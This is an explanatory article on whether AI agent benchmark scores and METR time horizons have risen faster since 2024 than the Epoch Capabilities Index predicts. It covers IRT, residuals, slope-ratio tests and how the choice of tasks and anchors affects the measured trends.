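# Growth of agent and long-task scores relative to general AI capability

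## What are the general capability factor and the agentic residual?

Developers and outside testers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on most others, so a single number per model, called the general capability factor, predicts a large part of the results. The residual is the part of a score that the factor doesn't predict, and the agentic residual is that part on agent benchmarks. In these benchmarks, a model works through a task over many steps with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, instead of answering one question. Agent scores and general capability have both risen steeply since 2024, but no published study fully settles whether agent scores have risen by more than general capability predicts.

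### Why one number predicts so much

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair. For each pair it computed a rank correlation, which is 1 when both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

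Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of model release dates. As Epoch points out, one of its data series runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released after November 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate highly over six years of models and still rank models released around the same time quite differently, and residuals consist of those differences.

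Psychologists found the same pattern in people. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, underlies the positive correlations among mental tests. Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, separates the variation that many tests share from the variation specific to one test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to language models, treating tasks as the test items and models as the test takers. The paper describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. A general factor describes a pattern in benchmark scores and does not show whether anything inside the models corresponds to it.

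How dominant the general factor looks depends on which models and benchmarks are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Yet HumanEval, one of those five and a test of short programming tasks, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge that was not among the five. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an early factor analysis of 29 models that found separate but moderately correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) warns that results of this kind depend heavily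 on the choice of models and benchmarks. Residuals depend on the same choices, since they are whatever the chosen factor does not explain.

### Two ways to extract the factor

Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It looks for the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. Having found one, it looks for another that is uncorrelated with it and captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The weight of a benchmark in such a sum shows how strongly its scores depend on that component, which statisticians call the benchmark's loading. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the leading component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Among the heaviest, the weights ran from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond,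 a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. (A much smaller component, of borderline significance, sets several agent benchmarks against vision and mathematics.)

The method needs a score for every model on every benchmark, but nobody runs every model on every test, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar models. Item response theory (IRT) avoids this step by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, from whatever scores exist. Educational testers devised it to compare students who had taken different exams.

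The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the most widely used estimate of general capability in this debate, takes the IRT route. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach, and the core of it is one formula:

predicted score = σ(α[C − D])

Here C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50% when C equals D. The curve flattens far above or below that point, so a benchmark is no longer useful for comparing strong models once they all score near 100%.

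Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The formula does not determine a unique scale. Adding ten points to every C and D leaves its predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the record as of November 2026 as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2.

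The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An AI model is included only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative. The fit does not use release dates, computing power or the developer's identity. In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the statistical model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. This version produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and an AI model's published ECI is the average of its capability range.

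The index uses only each benchmark's overall score, whereas textbook IRT uses the right or wrong answer to each question. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence, even though the underlying data would be the same. The factor thus depends on the mix of benchmarks. An index with many agent benchmarks would track agent performance more closely and leave a smaller agentic residual.

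Neither method explains why a single number summarizes benchmark scores so well. Epoch's essay on principal components describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but developers pay for progress on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The difference matters for the residual because, if the contingent explanation is right, a developer could push agent skills ahead of the rest by spending more on them.

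### Agent benchmarks and time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives agents a task called munge_data. The agent receives example files that show JSON data (a common text format for structured records) first in one layout and then in another. It has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes. The agent can open the files, draft a script, run it, read the error messages and try again, and a program scores the result. In such a task, unlike in an exam question, each action depends on the results of earlier ones.

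A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop, one step at a time. An agent here means a model plus a scaffold, so an agent score measures the two together. The scaffold can greatly affect that score. EconoTimes (2026), an online news outlet, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup of the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% in a setup with an adapter for OpenAI's own system.

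METR condenses agent results into a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means the working time of a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them, ran each agent about eight times per task, and fitted this curve:

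probability of success = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the geometric mean of the times humans took to complete the task, counting only successful attempts. For each agent, the fit estimates h and β. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent's predicted chance of success is one half, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The formula resembles the ECI's because Kwa and colleagues drew on IRT, but they measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how badly models do on it. The time horizon therefore has a meaning outside the comparison of models, but it also depends on the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in those timings. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals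 would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time, the time the frontier horizon takes to double, moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. This is reassuring for the study of trends, though the analysis could not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa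 and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes.

### The residual

On a single benchmark, the residual is the actual score minus the score that the ECI formula predicts. ECI points are a better unit than percentage points for comparing residuals across benchmarks, because the same percentage-point residual can correspond to different amounts of ECI. For example, the formula predicts that a model with an ECI of 150 will score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. If the model beats both predictions by eight percentage points, that surplus equals about two ECI points on ARC-AGI and about four on WeirdML, based on the slopes that Epoch gives.

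Epoch AI publishes figures from which such residuals can be calculated. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index, but uses only the benchmarks in one domain to find the capability value that best fits a model's scores. If a model has a software-engineering ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it performs on software benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 160 normally would, and its residual is +5. The gap between its performance on software benchmarks and on all other benchmarks is somewhat wider, because the software benchmarks also count towards the 155.

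Software engineering is an imperfect proxy for agent work. OSWorld, for example, is an agent benchmark that tests how well a model operates a desktop computer, which has little to do with writing software. Another way to measure a residual is to use time horizons. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. By that rule, a model whose time horizon is twice what its ECI predicts has a residual of one doubling, or about five points.

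Residuals tend to be small compared with the differences between generations of models. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found that the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The remainder is partly noise, but it also has a pattern. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) likewise finds one general factor, along with leftover correlations between questions with similar content, such as mathematics questions from different benchmarks.

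"Residual" can mean three different things, and people often confuse them when arguing about agents. The first is the residual of a single model, such as its software ECI minus its general ECI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and a software ECI of 164, so its residual is −2. Claude Fable 5.1 has a general ECI of 164 and a software ECI of 167, so its residual is +3.

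A developer's models can also show a similar residual across generations. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Anthropic's models score above their general index on software in most generations. Fable 5.1's residual of +3 fits that pattern, so it isn't evidence of a recent change.

A residual trend is a change in the residual from earlier models to later ones. A claim that agent scores have grown relative to general capability since 2024 requires such a trend. If a developer's models have a residual of +3 in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the residual is consistently positive but has no trend. The average residual can also rise without any developer changing, because the mix of models shifts. This happens if a company with a consistently high residual supplies a fifth of the models in an early sample and half of those in a later one. Epoch's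 domain figures cannot show whether there is a residual trend, since the method scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

If the trend is real, scaffolding could explain it. Later models may run inside better software, in which case agent scores would rise faster than the ability of the models themselves. METR's practice makes this possible. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most of the models in the original study ran in one common scaffold, but METR now chooses among several for each new model.

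Another possible explanation is post-training, which is all the training a model receives after it first learns to predict text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. On this explanation, agent scores rise more than other scores because developers train newer models directly on agent tasks. Programming and mathematics suit this kind of training because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

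The remaining explanation is that keeping a long piece of work on course may be a separate ability, one that short questions barely measure and that has improved faster than other abilities.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they are hard to separate from outside a laboratory. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on pre-training (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment, and describes an update to the company's Codex "harness" (another word for a scaffold) as a separate change. It reports that the new model and the new harness together complete web tasks 1.9 times faster, but gives no figure for either alone. Post-training could also be what produces a long-task capability, in which case the two explanations would describe the cause and the effect of a single development.

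## Can growth in the residual be told apart from growth in the factor?

Growth in the residual can only partly be told apart from growth in the factor. Benchmark scores can reveal a change in how fast agent ability grows relative to general capability, but not a steady difference in pace, because the usual statistical methods absorb a steady difference when they set their scales.

### How a steady difference disappears

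Epoch AI's domain-specific ECI seems like the natural tool for finding a residual trend, especially since users can build an index from benchmarks they choose. The method keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and refits each model's capability using only the domain's benchmarks. Epoch AI then shifts and rescales the results so that the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, stay at 130 and 150.

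This last step removes any lasting difference in pace between general and agent ability. Suppose that between the two anchors, raw general ability rises by 2 units and raw agent ability by 3. Both rises are scaled to 20 points, so a unit of general ability is worth 10 points and a unit of agent ability about 6.7. If a later model adds another 2 units of general ability and another 3 of agent ability, it scores 170 on both indices. Its residual is zero, although agent ability has grown one and a half times as fast throughout. This is why Epoch warns against using its domain figures to compare long-term progress.

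Leaving out the rescaling would not solve the problem, because the general index has already absorbed much of the difference. Suppose that every model's agent ability is 1.5 times its general capability, C. On an agent benchmark with slope α and difficulty D, both in units of agent ability, the predicted score is

σ(α[1.5C − D]) = σ(1.5α[C − D/1.5])

The right-hand side is the ordinary ECI formula with a slope of 1.5α and a difficulty of D/1.5. The general index can therefore fit these scores perfectly by giving agent benchmarks steeper slopes. The same scores can be described as agent ability growing 50% faster or as agent benchmarks separating models more sharply.

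A change in the ratio of agent gains to general gains does show up in the residual. If a model released after GPT-5 adds 2 units of general ability but 4.5 of agent ability, it scores 170 on the general index and 180 on the agent index, a residual of +10. Epoch says its domain figures can reveal one-off jumps like this, as well as a model family that moves from underperforming to overperforming in a domain. The software surplus of Anthropic's Claude models is visible because it is a difference between one developer's models and everyone else's.

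The choice of anchors can also create a false trend. Suppose again that agent ability rises 3 units for every 2 of general ability, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was half a unit better at agent work than other models of the same general ability. The 20 points between the anchors now cover 2.5 units of agent ability instead of 3, so each unit is worth 8 points. An ordinary model of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generation, with a general index of 130, gets an agent index of 126. The later model, with a general index of 170, gets an agent index of 174. The residual appears to rise from −4 to +4, though the ratio of agent to general ability gains never changed.

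### Other ways to lose the trend

The general index contains agent benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* counted nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, including OSWorld, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons. Part of any surge in agent ability therefore raises the index instead of the residual.

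How much of the agent lead drops out of the residual depends on the weight of agent benchmarks in the index. If they carry a quarter of the weight and agent ability runs eight points ahead of everything else, the index rises by two points and the measured residual is six. If they carry half the weight in the next generation, the same lead gives a residual of four. A lead that grew from eight points to twelve over that time would give a residual of six in both generations, showing no trend. The weight can shift in practice, since Epoch keeps adding benchmarks and testers give old and new models different ones.

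Epoch AI's cybersecurity index comes closer to separating the two kinds of growth. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 of them in a separate fit and shows the result beside the published general index, which cybersecurity scores barely affect. However, the method still rescales to the two anchors, so it also hides long-term differences in pace.

Missing scores are a harder problem, because rearranging the existing data can't fix them. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, including an agentic ability. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only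 after the researchers assumed an ordering of the human groups in the data and assumed that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before.

The assumption about model families is reasonable, but it builds an upward slope into the agent ability of any model with few agent scores. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs moved nine models from 2022 and 2023 up the agentic scale and nine small models from 2023 and 2024 down it. The results for frontier models did not change, but measuring growth since 2024 requires a starting point, and the runs give different ones. Data is also missing for newer models, since eight of the older question-answering benchmarks had no scores for any model released after about mid-2024.

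Principal component analysis has a different weakness. It requires the agent component to be uncorrelated with general capability, which has risen steadily over time, so the agent component cannot contain a steady rise of its own. Suppose general capability gains one unit in each of five generations, and the true agent surplus is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line from the surplus leaves 0.6, −0.1, −0.8, −0.5 and 0.8. The surplus now appears to fall and then recover, and the oldest generation, which had none, appears to have nearly as much as the newest. Statisticians can allow correlated factors instead, but then they need more data to tell the factors apart.

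### Does capability have a scale at all?

Everything so far has assumed that capability can be measured in units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can do this at present. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which one more degree is the same amount of extra heat anywhere. Scores on a mathematics test do not. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. A test that is loosely linked to ability can rank people, but it reveals little about the size of the gaps between them.

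In the ECI, the sizes of the gaps come from the S-shaped curve, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at the top and bottom. It fitted the scores about equally well, so the choice of curve can't be settled from the data. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so the broad picture barely depends on the curve.

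Lewis sees a more serious problem: benchmark designers build tests to separate the models available at the time, so the tests change along with the models. IRT can distinguish improvement in the models from changes in the tests only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, IRT can only rank the models.

Lewis uses this to question whether the well-known 2024 speed-ups in progress on the ECI and METR's time horizon confirm each other. Many new benchmarks also appeared that year in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If the new benchmarks measure something closer to what the new models do well, the ECI will rise faster even when the models improve at their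 old pace.

METR's task collection has a similar division. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another set. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement will appear to speed up once models have mastered the short ones. METR's scores do start rising faster at about 25%. Growth in both measures could therefore have sped up because testers started giving reasoning tasks to reasoning models.

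The case is far from conclusive, as Lewis says. The new benchmarks may be sharper, in which case the statistical model has correctly adjusted for that. Old benchmarks may also look less sharp only because recent models, which supply most of the scores, sit near the top of them. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark on which progress did not speed up, fits Lewis's account because it is a single test with a shallow slope. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at WeirdML's setting, which allows models five attempts and no outside tools. Only about a year of WeirdML results predates reasoning models, which is too little to decide between the two explanations.

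This objection matters more for the residual than for either trend alone, because a residual trend compares gaps on two scales, each of which may have stretched by an unknown amount in 2024. A distortion in the time horizon could create an apparent rise in the agent surplus, and a distortion in the general index could hide a real one. The choice of tasks alone can change the estimated trend considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports an estimated doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days on the earlier set of tasks.

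### Comparing slopes before and after a date

The best reply to Lewis uses a ratio of slopes, which doesn't require a common unit. If a measure x is rescaled linearly to y = a + b·x, the slope of y is b times the slope of x, both before and after any chosen date. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one cancels b, so the ratio is the same on either scale.

If agent ability rises by 3 units a year before 2024 and 6 a year afterwards, its slope ratio is 2. If general ability goes from 2 units a year to 3, its ratio is 1.5. Agent ability therefore sped up more, and the two ratios are the same whatever anchors are chosen. Lewis accepts the arithmetic, noting that the ratio of two temperature gaps is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI likewise calls the absolute slope of the ECI meaningless but treats relative changes in it as informative. The 90% acceleration in the ECI and the 40%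 acceleration in METR's time horizon, both reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, can therefore be compared even though the first is measured in index points and the second in doublings.

However, the test can detect only a change in how fast agent ability grows relative to general ability, not whether agent ability has always grown faster. If it has grown 1.5 times as fast as general ability both before and after 2024, the two slope ratios are equal, so the test would miss the difference.

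The slope ratio also changes under a nonlinear rescaling. A time horizon that starts at 10 minutes and doubles every six months reaches 40 minutes after one year and 160 after two. It gains 30 minutes in the first year and 120 in the second, a slope ratio of 4, but if progress is counted in doublings, it gains two each year and the ratio is 1. Lewis gives a real example in which Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the gain in minutes between two successive versions exceeds all earlier progress. Counting doublings avoids that odd result, but it is also a choice, and going from one minute to two may not be as large an advance as going from eight hours to sixteen.

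Even on an agreed scale, the ratio can depend on very few models. Anthropic applied the test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published on the model's abilities and risks. It built its own version of the ECI from internal results, kept only the models that had set a new record, and fitted one line before a breakpoint and another after it. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three releases before Mythos Preview. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable choice could have made the new model look stronger or weaker.

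Such an estimate can depend heavily on which models it includes. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, quotes Anthropic's later figures. Mythos Preview stood about 5.8 points above the line through the eight earlier record-setters, while Claude Opus 4.7, released after it, stood only about 1 point above. Opus 4.7 did not enter the slope calculation because it set no record. Counting only record-setters keeps an exceptional model in the trend but excludes a weaker successor that might have lowered the slope.

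### What a sound test needs

A sound test would start with a general factor estimated without any agent tasks. The analyst would have to fit the whole index using only other benchmarks, such as science questions and mathematics problems. Dropping the agent benchmarks after a joint fit would leave their influence on the estimated difficulties and slopes of the others. The same set of non-agent benchmarks would also need to cover the whole period, so that the mix does not drift towards the strengths of newer models.

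Agent performance needs a unit that doesn't depend on comparing models with each other, and human working time is the best candidate available. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in the human timings affect the level of the horizon far more than its growth, and Lewis gives a reason to expect this. Slower workers would multiply all the task times by roughly the same factor, which would change every horizon but not the doubling time. Only a bias that grows with difficulty, such as the one ErnestScribbler could not test, would change the doubling time. The tasks must also be hard enough for the newest models, and METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even its revised collection had relatively few tasks that those models could not do.

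With both measures, the analyst could use the earlier models to estimate how many points of the agent-free factor go with each doubling of the time horizon, then check whether the estimate holds for later models. If a doubling went with five points among earlier models and four among later ones, agent performance would have grown faster than the factor predicted. It would still be unclear whether the relationship had changed or had been curved from the start.

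Telling the two apart requires models from both before and after 2024, each tested on both measures under the same settings. Existing data often don't keep the settings the same. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, so a model's science and agent scores may come from different settings.

Having the same models on both measures also makes it possible to compare the time horizons of an older and a newer model with equal general capability. This comparison holds even under a curved rescaling, because stretching either scale cannot separate two equal values or reverse the order of two horizons. If the newer model has the longer horizon in pair after pair, the residual has risen. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.3 and a September 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 142.1. Such matches are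 approximate, since the uncertainty range is about four points wide for o1 and eight for Gemini, so the comparison would need many pairs. The newer model will also often be a small, cheap one matched with an older flagship, so the two may differ in size as well as date.

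## Have time horizons risen faster than the general index since 2024?

Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so the general index accounts for most of the acceleration in time horizons. Some comparisons of individual models favour newer agents, but the differences are small relative to the measurement uncertainty.

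### How fast time horizons have grown

METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 times a year. The periods overlap, so the 196-day figure includes the fast recent years. It also mixes two sets of tasks, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models on its new tasks.

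The choice of tasks has a large effect on these figures. In January METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. METR also switched evaluation software, but attributes only a small share of the changes to that. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

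In an analysis of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) likewise ranks the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any statistical choice. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours. They differ in topic and messiness, so a model's horizon depends partly on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. The human timings are also weakest for the longest tasks, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

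By the autumn of 2026, the best models had become too capable for this collection of tasks to measure well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. It reports a doubling time of about 110 days, or 3.3 doublings a year. That is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but the change of tasks in January had by itself moved the estimate by 20 days, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

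### How fast the general index has grown

Epoch AI fits one line to the reasoning models that set a record on the index at release, and another to the non-reasoning models that led their own group. The first line rises by 14 points a year and covers 13 models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rises by 6 points a year and covers ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The lines overlap for more than five months, so this is a comparison of two types of model and not strictly of two periods.

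In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, Fable 5 held the record on the general index with a score of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). The record has since risen quickly, and in November *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

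Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, extended to November, gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about six points above the trend, near the top of that interval. A small part of the gap may arise because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift old values slightly.

### Comparing the two accelerations

On these figures, growth in time horizons has sped up no more than growth in the general index. The two measures use different units, but we can compare how much each one's slope increased. Before rounding, Epoch's earlier line rises by 6.4 points a year and its later line by 14.2, a ratio of 2.2. METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days also give a ratio of 2.2, or 1.8 if the 110 days from November replaces the 89.

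However, the periods do not match. METR's 196-day doubling time covers 2019 to 2025, so it includes part of the acceleration and makes the ratio for time horizons too low. Epoch's slower line begins only in 2023. In April 2026, Epoch AI made a sounder comparison by applying the same procedure to both series over similar dates.

In that study, Epoch tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Epoch built the mathematics index by applying item response theory to results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, mock AIME competition papers and the MathArena project. It then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

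A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a rigid one, even if the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured the error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated. The first cut-off was January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI. Epoch also selected the data points in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large developers. One version filled in daily values between releases, because more frequent releases can make a company's progress seem faster than it is.

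The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described each one best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study does not establish an exact growth rate. It also does not isolate a cause, because developers began using more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months.

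On WeirdML, by contrast, a single straight line predicted best, though little of its data comes from before reasoning models.

The acceleration fits poorly with a division between agent work and everything else. Scores on mathematics problems also sped up, whereas they would have been expected to continue at their old pace if the acceleration had come from agent ability alone. WeirdML, in which a model writes and revises code, showed no acceleration, even though it has more in common with METR's tasks than mathematics problems do.

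Still, the range of "two to three times" is wide enough to allow a moderate difference between the index and time horizons. If the index had sped up by a factor of two and time horizons by a factor of three, each index point would now bring 50% more time-horizon doublings than before. An earlier Epoch analysis found that the ECI had accelerated more, by 90% compared with 40% for time horizons.

### Converting points into doublings

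Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a rule from the index's launch that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the index's growth of 14 points a year should produce 2.8 doublings a year. METR's latest trend is 3.3 doublings a year, which would mean time horizons are growing faster than the rule predicts by half a doubling a year, equivalent to between two and three index points.

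This surplus probably comes from using an outdated rate to convert between index points and horizon doublings. In Epoch's September 2026 data, GPT-5 is 23.8 points above the original GPT-4. On METR's old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes and GPT-4's was 5.4 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings. Each doubling therefore corresponds to 5.1 points, which matches the launch rule almost exactly. On the tasks METR adopted in January, the horizons are 214 and 3.5 minutes, a difference of 5.9 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to only 4.0 points.

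At four index points per doubling, a rise of 14 points a year would predict 3.5 doublings in time horizon, slightly more than the 3.3 in METR's latest trend. The surplus in time-horizon growth has disappeared only because METR's measurements of two old models changed. METR's January estimate of 4.1 doublings a year since 2024 would still leave a surplus of about 0.6. Neither conclusion is secure, because GPT-4's index value has a 90% interval more than nine points wide. That uncertainty alone allows 3.4 to 4.9 points per doubling, or 2.8 to 4.2 doublings a year, which includes both of METR's growth rates.

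A longer series of models shows whether the number of index points per doubling of the time horizon has changed. If agent abilities were growing faster than general capability, later doublings would come with smaller index gains than earlier ones.

| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | 50% time horizon in minutes (95% interval) | ECI points per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
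| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | 60 (32–106) | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 121 (74–201) | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 (anchor) | 214 (117–480) | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 320 (170–729) | No gain in ECI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 719 (318–3,960) | 3.9 |

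The index values come from Epoch's September data, and the first five horizons come from METR's January release. METR added Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in March it corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve-fitting that keeps estimates from becoming too extreme. Lewis gives 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 293 for Opus 4.5, which suggests that the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 horizon by about 8%. The last row of the table starts from 293 minutes so that both of its horizons include the correction. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and warns against taking the estimate of about 12 hours literally.

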